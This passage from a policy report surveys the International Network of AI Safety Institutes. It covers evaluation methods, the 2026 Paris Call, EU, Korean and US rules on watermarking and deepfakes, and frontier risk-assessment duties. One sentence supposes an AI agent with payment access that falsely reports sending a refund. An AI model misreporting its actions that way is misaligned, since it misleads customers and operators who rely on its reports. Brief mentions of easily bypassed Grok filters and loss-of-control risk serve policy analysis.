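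It made sense for the Network to start with automated tests, because it expects them to be among the first that new evaluators run. Its guide recommends combining them with other kinds of test. The Network also hopes to cover some of the missing subjects later, beginning with agents. But guidance on agents would improve another measurement and still leave evaluators to interpret the results themselves. In the mission statement, the members had planned to work together on both tests and interpretation. The Network's guide has no counterpart to the third part of the NIST draft, which covers analysing and reporting results.

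### Should evaluations use risk models?

A risk model describes how a measured property of an AI system could lead to harm. For the test above, it might describe how criminals who lack the skill to find software flaws could use an AI system to find them, then steal data from firms that are slow to repair their software. Evaluators can use the risk model to decide what else to measure. For example, they might check whether most criminals already know of more flaws than they can use, because if so, a system that is better at finding flaws will not add much harm.

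One of the five open questions that UK AISI published in February 2026 was whether evaluations should use risk models. The argument in favour was that, at their best, risk models tie a test to a concrete scenario and keep evaluators from measuring abstract abilities. But people at the San Diego meeting pointed out that many evaluations do not measure risk at all. Someone who compares models on a public benchmark, for instance to decide which one to buy, does not need a risk model.

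The objection is correct that some evaluations can do without a risk model, but that is no reason to leave one out when the result will support a claim about danger. In 2024 the same governments had described a chain from a type of harm to a safeguard, and that chain is hard to follow without a risk model. The members could have agreed on a narrower rule, that anyone who uses a test as evidence of risk should explain the connection. They came close to it by asking evaluators to justify claims about real-world effects. In the July guide they also suggest using threat models, which describe who might cause harm and how, when a benchmark measures something related to, but not the same as, what the evaluator wants to know.

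The EU AI Office may have gone further. Canada's contribution to a series of papers on the open questions cites a post by the office's Safety Unit in discussing the need to specify which risks or opportunities an evaluator is testing for, so the post is probably about risk models. UK AISI did not include it when summarising the members' papers in July.

### What should evaluators publish?

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper from the Canadian AI safety institute on the website of Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends that evaluators be as open as possible by default. At a minimum, it says, they should explain the purpose of the evaluation, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result, and any conflict of interest. Disclosing conflicts is useful because evaluators often depend on a company for access.

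The paper recommends reporting a confidence interval with almost every score. For a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, it gives a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

They also give reasons for withholding information, which the joint statement had left largely to the assessor's judgement. An evaluator might hold back questions about making weapons, or methods for getting round safeguards. Test questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which would make the test useless. They think evaluators would have to keep a large share of the questions secret to prevent this, because developers can use the published ones to generate similar training material. The safety institutes could hold the secret questions.

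The public would see enough to understand the result, governments and other trusted bodies could see more, and the developer might need a full account of any weaknesses in order to fix them. This is a practical answer to the conflict between openness and security. The paper does not include a company's commercial interests among its reasons for secrecy, whereas the joint statement allowed for them. A paper by one institute does not change what the ten members endorsed, but critics of a heavily redacted report could cite it.

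The paper also touches on another of the open questions, how flexible report templates should be. It predicts that evaluators will use templates more and argues that templates should stay flexible, because rigid ones could encourage developers to game them.

### Can evaluators set a threshold for a whole system?

Most research has studied AI models alone, but people use products that combine models with filters, search tools and access to company records. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) is about this difference. A model that invents facts might get a historical date wrong. With the same fault, a customer service chatbot could invent a refund policy, and an agent with access to the payment system might send the wrong refund or falsely report sending one. The institute therefore recommends testing a system through the interface customers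 use, with copies of its real tools and filters, in an isolated environment so that mistakes do not affect live accounts.

The paper comes closer than anything else in the series to the old idea of a risk tolerance. It acknowledges that no universal pass mark exists and offers two substitutes. Evaluators can list failures that are unacceptable however well the system does otherwise, then fix them and retest until none remain. Where an absolute threshold is hard to define, they can compare the system with an earlier version, with people doing the same job or with similar products.

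Both substitutes need care. If a chatbot handles 100 realistic test conversations without revealing a customer's data, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, since a system with that rate would pass the test about 5% of the time. At 10,000 conversations a day, that is up to 300 leaks a day. A comparison with an earlier version shows only that the new one is no worse, so if the old one was unsafe, the new one may be too. The institute recommends continued monitoring after release, which would catch some of the failures a small test misses.

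### How much testing is enough?

INESIA, France's institute for AI evaluation and security, wrote a paper on what evaluators should do when time, money and access are short. According to UK AISI's summary, they should first work out which decision the test will inform, for whom, and what result would change it. They should then start with light testing and go deeper only if it finds something. This revives part of what the members meant by "actionable" in 2024. Under INESIA's approach, evaluators would spend the money on another test if a company would release its model whatever the score.

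Staff from the EU AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre took up a related problem in *Science* in February 2026. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) explains how they adapted proportionality, a principle of EU law, to evaluations of AI risk. It has three steps:

1. **Suitability:** does the evaluation provide enough information about a specific risk? A general knowledge quiz would fail as a test for bioweapons risk.
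2. **Necessity:** is there a less burdensome evaluation that is about as informative? If two tests are equally good and only one requires the developer to hand over sensitive data, the evaluator should use the other.
3. **Balancing:** is the information worth the burden?

The suitability step is one answer to the question about risk models, at least for evaluations of risk, because judging whether a test is informative about a specific risk requires some idea of how the test and the risk are connected.

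Balancing information against burden is the hardest step, because the two have no common unit. Suppose a two-day automated test would reduce the uncertainty about a risk by a fifth, and a three-month study with volunteers would reduce it by half. The study gives two and a half times as much information but takes about 45 times as long. Whether the extra information is worth the time depends on how bad the harm could be and how soon someone has to decide. The paper recommends that researchers record the effectiveness and burden of each evaluation and compare them across evaluations, which would at least make the trade-off visible.

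The paper was written in a personal capacity, so it does not commit the Commission. The Network's members nevertheless refer to it in their July guide for evaluators with limited resources. The guide leaves open which checks these evaluators should prioritize, and whether versions of a test that use less computing power count as good practice.

### The declaration of November 2026

Risk management came up again in a separate agreement, which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November 2026. The French presidency published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The Dutch government's version, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks. The framework is to focus on dangerous misuse, including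 cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control over AI systems. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include testing tools and the results of risk assessments.

This is much closer to the 2024 roadmap than anything the Network has published. The signatories mention the Network, but only to say it can help make evaluation methods and results easier to compare and more accessible to countries in different regions.

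Only four of the Network's ten members signed the Paris Call: Canada, France, Japan and the UK. The United States, the EU, Australia, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore did not. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, while Google, Meta and xAI did not. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA said the text was too weak to be effective. The signatories set no date for the framework and did not say how much risk it should allow.

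## Have member governments put these ideas into law or guidance?

Several members now have rules that resemble the Network's ideas, but the Network probably caused few of them. The EU and South Korea require companies to mark AI-generated content. The EU also expects developers of the most advanced models to assess risks in steps that closely match those in the joint statement. Work on most of these rules began before the San Francisco meeting. The only clear reference to the Network is in the EU's code for advanced models, which mentions it as a possible source of information about risks.

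### Who has to mark or label synthetic content?

| Rule | Who is bound | What they must do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, marking | Companies that offer generative AI in the EU | Put a machine-readable mark in the output | In force, for older systems only since 2 December |
| EU AI Act, labelling | Organisations and professionals that publish deepfakes or certain AI-written texts | Add a label that people can see or hear | In force since 2 August 2026 |
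| EU AI Act, ban on intimate deepfakes | Makers and professional users of AI systems | Prevent such images with adequate safeguards, or not offer the system | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Companies that develop or offer AI products | Tell users about the AI and label its output | In force since 22 January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year for fines |
| Australia, guidance for businesses | Nobody | Consider labels, watermarks and metadata | Voluntary, since late 2025 |
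| United States, Take It Down Act | People who publish intimate images, and online platforms | Not publish them without consent, and remove them on request | In force, for platforms since 19 May 2026 |

South Korean companies have some choice in how they label AI output. They must label realistic deepfakes in a way that people notice. For other output, they may use an invisible, machine-readable mark if they also tell users at least once, in words or sound, that AI made it. A company that fails to tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,000). People who only use the tools, such as a film-maker with a subscription to a video generator, do not have to label what they publish.

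The Australian guidance is for businesses that make or publish AI-generated content. It recommends stronger measures where content could do more harm or where AI had a larger role in making it. A shop that tidies up a product photo might need no label, while a bank that sends customers a synthetic video of an adviser might use both a visible label and a watermark.

### The EU's two-layer mark

Article 50 of the AI Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. That gives companies too little detail to build from, so the European Commission had independent experts write a voluntary code of practice. The final version appeared on 10 June 2026, and *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) summarises what signatories commit to.

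*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) concluded that no single technique could meet all four requirements for most content that people share online. Signatories therefore have to use both signed, time-stamped metadata recording that AI made or changed the file and an invisible watermark, which may survive when the metadata does not. The code names no product for the metadata, but IPTC (2026) thinks only C2PA meets the description.

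Text copied from a chat window can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Very short texts need no mark, but companies have to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words). At that length, light editing defeated most of OpenAI's marks. Bontcheva and colleagues accept that watermarks are less reliable in shorter texts. To compensate, they let companies restrict text detectors to verified experts.

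Signatories must also offer a way to check for their marks, usually for free. By 2 February 2027, they must make these checks work together, either by passing a query to the right detector or by adding a public signpost that shows which company's detector to use. With a signpost, a teacher could avoid running every company's detector and getting false alarms from each. The signpost would help more with pictures than with pasted text, because in pasted text it would have to be a kind of watermark itself.

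The code does less about marks that disappear on social media. Companies promise to keep existing metadata when someone feeds a marked file into their AI systems. The promise doesn't cover a platform that strips metadata from an uploaded video without running it through an AI system. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) similarly says that the scheme's success could depend on whether platforms preserve the marks.

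It is also unclear how much AI editing triggers the marking duty. The duty does not cover AI that only assists with standard editing or leaves the content substantially unchanged. DLA Piper gives the examples of removing a blemish, adjusting colours and sharpening a picture with details that a model has guessed. The code does not set the point along that range at which a picture becomes synthetic. The Network raised much the same problem in its research agenda, and lawmakers had to write a rule before anyone had solved it.

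### Labels for deepfakes and news

Whoever publishes the content must label it. The duty covers deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. According to DLA Piper, content counts as a deepfake if viewers could believe the person or place it shows exists, even if it doesn't. A realistic image of a flood in an invented town could therefore need a label, but an image of a dragon over Paris would not.

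Publishers can use a free EU icon with the letters "AI". They should place it where people will notice it at once, start audio with a spoken notice, and repeat the label during long or live videos. Satire and fiction need only a notice that doesn't spoil the work, such as one in the end credits. AI-written text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper could probably use this exception for most of its articles if its editors review them.

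The law largely exempts private individuals because it does not cover people's personal, non-professional use of AI. A teenager who posts a fake video of a teacher as a joke does not have to label it under Article 50, though other laws may apply.

### How many companies have signed, and what happens to the rest?

By 18 November 2026 the code had 266 signatories, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 had signed the part on marking and 219 the part on labelling, so 56 had signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are among those committed to marking. xAI is not on the list.

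Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that stay out still have to obey the law. The European Commission explains that they have to convince the authorities that their own methods are adequate, and that different national authorities may each assess them. Signatories can rely on the code instead, because the Commission and a board of the EU's member states have found it adequate.

Fines for breaking the marking or labelling rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore be fined up to €30 million. The lower figure applies to small firms, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €60,000.

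The rules are too new for anyone to judge how well they work. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty (Lewis Silkin, 2026). The Commission published its final guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July (Faegre Drinker, 2026), less than two weeks before the first duties took effect.

### Laws on intimate deepfakes

The EU's newest rule, which lawmakers added to the AI Act in 2026, has applied since 2 December. It prohibits AI systems that produce realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that produce child sexual abuse material (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

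A company breaks the ban if its system is meant for this purpose. It can also break the ban with a general image tool if users can make such images in a foreseeable and repeatable way without much technical work, and the company lacks reasonable safeguards both to prevent this and to correct misuse that people report. Customers who use a system professionally break the ban only if they use it in order to make such images. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

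The condition about general tools could cover a case like Grok's, since getting round its filters took no technical skill. Under the new rule, a company with filters would still have to show that they were adequate for foreseeable misuse. Courts will have to decide what "adequate" means, and the Network's research agenda has not yet produced a benchmark to help them.

American federal law deals with the images after someone has made them. The Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-made ones. Offenders face up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Platforms have to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and try to find identical copies. This duty began in May 2026, about four months after the worst of the Grok scandal. The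 Act does not require AI developers to install safeguards or mark their output, so victims still have to do most of the work of finding images and requesting their removal.

Other members also have criminal laws on deepfakes. Sharing sexual deepfakes of adults without their consent has been a federal crime in Australia since September 2024. The British Parliament went further in June 2025 and made it an offence to create such an image or ask someone else to make it. According to DLA Piper, the law France passed in May 2024 covers spreading AI-generated images or words of an identifiable person without consent, unless the content is obviously artificial or labelled as such, and has a separate offence for sexual deepfakes.

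### Canada, Japan, Singapore and Kenya

None of these four members appears to have a general law requiring companies to mark AI-generated content, although all support the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' research agenda. Canada has relied on a voluntary code from September 2023. Companies that signed it promised to develop a free and reliable way to detect their systems' output, such as a watermark, starting with sound and pictures.

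Japan's 2025 AI law contains no fines. It lets the government investigate harmful uses and give advice, but leaves marking synthetic content to voluntary guidelines for businesses. Singapore's May 2024 framework for generative AI recommends watermarks and signed records of origin, along with work to help people understand them. Singapore has a binding rule only for elections. An October 2024 amendment to its election law bans publishing realistic fakes of candidates during an election period, even if they are labelled.

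Kenya's national AI strategy, launched in March 2025, is a plan for building skills, infrastructure and governance up to 2030. It does not require companies to mark AI-generated content. Kenya may still benefit somewhat from other countries' rules, because a company that builds watermarking for the EU can easily leave it on everywhere. But a Kenyan fact-checker would have to ask the company for access to a text detector, and no Kenyan regulator would have a duty to help.

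### The EU's steps for assessing risk

The EU has a separate code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code, from July 2025, is for developers of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting describe it as the best framework of its kind in the world. Developers can choose to follow it to meet their duties under the AI Act. The table compares its steps with the joint statement.

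| Step | EU safety chapter | Joint statement |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | Search for risks in five broad areas, and always include four named ones | Set priorities by severity, likelihood and society's ability to cope, with no list |
| Model them | Write scenarios and trace how each risk could lead to harm | Connect what a model can do with harm to people |
| Evaluate | Run state-of-the-art tests, including open-ended ones, and give outside evaluators free access | Use several methods that others can repeat |
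| Estimate | Judge the probability and severity of harm, in numbers or words | Make estimates that evidence could prove wrong |
| Compare | Use measurable levels set in advance, with a safety margin | A risk tolerance "can" be part of the assessment |
| Decide | Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable | The result should help someone decide |
| Repeat | Reassess after important changes, and usually update the report every six months | Reassess at regular intervals, with no length given |

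Under the EU's rules on risk assessment, every developer has to consider four risks: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, large cyberattacks, and the manipulation of large populations or powerful people. The rules also give a small place to a subject from the Network's work on synthetic content, by including child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) among the examples that developers should draw on when they look for further risks.

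The biggest difference is the safety margin, which deals with how sure an assessor should be, a point missing from the joint statement. Suppose a company sets 100 hacking tasks and decides that a model that can solve at least 60 needs stronger safeguards before release. Its new model solves 50. In past tests, poor prompts led the company to undercount what a model could solve by up to 8 tasks, and it expects improvements after release to add 5 more. The cautious figure is 50 + 8 + 5 = 63, so the model needs the stronger safeguards even though it scored below 60.

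This improves on the joint statement, but developers keep a lot of discretion. The margin has to be "appropriate", with no minimum size. If the company in the example had chosen a margin of 5 tasks, its figure would have been 55, and it could have released the model as it was. The company also sets the limit of 60 itself. However, it has to justify both choices to the EU AI Office, which gives the regulator specific choices to dispute.

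Developers can express their estimates in words such as "moderate", which makes the estimates hard to check, as Anthropic's risk report showed. The choice of words matters more here than under the joint statement, because a developer that cannot call the risk acceptable is not allowed to proceed. It must then hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards, and start again from the first step.

Under the chapter, the AI Office receives the full assessment, with redactions only where national security law requires them. The public gets a summary, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Outside evaluators get free access to the strongest version of a model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, and a developer normally can't hold back their findings for more than 30 business days.

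### Who has to follow the safety chapter?

The chapter's drafters expected only 5 to 15 companies to fall under these rules. The AI Act presumes that a model is advanced enough for the rules to apply if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the drafters warned that hundreds of models could pass that mark within a few years. A voice-cloning start-up that trains its own small model would normally be outside the rules, even if its customers used the model to defraud many people.

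The underlying duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Most of the leading American developers signed the code, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter. When Grok's safeguards failed a few months later, the Commission could not yet order changes or impose fines under these rules.

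Competition may also weaken the limits that companies set in advance. Some developers have "marginal-risk" clauses, under which they might release a riskier model if a competitor has already done so. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office told signatories on 17 July 2026 that they could use such a clause only in exceptional circumstances and with proper evidence and procedures. A ban would have been clearer. If two companies each release a model because the other might, both could exceed a limit that neither would have exceeded alone.

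### What do California and New York ask of developers?

The United States has no federal law of this kind, and the only binding rules are at the state level. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024) invited comments until 15 March 2025 on a second draft of non-binding advice about how developers should manage the risk that people misuse their models.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, test models against them, reduce the risks and use outside assessors. The framework must also explain how they take national and international standards into account. Developers must normally report serious incidents within 15 days.

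New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires much the same, but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Under both laws, fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

Like the Network's members, the two states let whoever does the assessment set the thresholds, but California can fine a developer that breaks its own published framework. This gives developers a reason to follow their frameworks, but also to promise less in them so that they are less likely to break them.

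### Did the Network influence any of these rules?

Most of the rules were probably not based on the network's ideas, because they or the bills behind them predate its San Francisco meeting. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, as Cooley notes, and already included the duties to mark content and assess advanced models. The French and Australian laws on sexual deepfakes also predate the meeting. American senators introduced the Take It Down bill in June 2024. The South Korean parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, five weeks after the meeting, but the act combined 19 earlier bills. California's law grew out of SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024.

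The EU's marking code is a better candidate, because drafting began in November 2025, four months after the research agenda appeared. The code also covers several of the agenda's topics, such as benchmarks and how different standards work together. But the Commission lists a public consultation and studies it commissioned as the main inputs, and does not mention the Network. The agenda's topics were also common knowledge among specialists by then. Still, the AI Office belongs to the Network and ran the drafting, so its staff could have brought ideas from the Network into the code without recording the source. The ban on intimate deepfakes came months after the Grok scandal, which is a much more likely cause than the research agenda.

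Australia's guidance has the closest institutional link to the research agenda. The department that co-led the agenda issued the guidance about five months later. Work on the agenda may well have shaped the guidance, or the department may have drawn on the same experts for both.

The code's safety chapter most resembles the Network's work, but it is hard to tell whether the Network influenced it, because the AI Office coordinated the joint statement while also organising the code. The Commission had appointed the chapter's drafters before the San Francisco meeting, and they published a first draft on 14 November 2024, six days before the joint statement. That draft already had developers identify and analyse risks under a safety framework, so the joint statement can't have been the source of that basic process, though it could have affected the three later versions. It is at least as plausible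 that the AI Act and the first draft influenced the joint statement, since the EU officials who coordinated it already had both texts.

Both texts also have related predecessors, including the companies' commitments of May 2024 and the G7's code of conduct of October 2023. In that code, the G7 had already asked developers to assess risks throughout a model's life and to develop watermarks or similar techniques. If European, American and Asian officials all started from these earlier documents, their rules would look alike even if none had read the joint statement.

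The Network has a formal way to influence developers in Europe. Signatories of the safety chapter must take account of relevant information from the Network when they list a model's risks, but only if the AI Office has endorsed that information for this purpose. The Network's guidance since then has been about how to run tests, so it has given the AI Office little information about particular risks to endorse.
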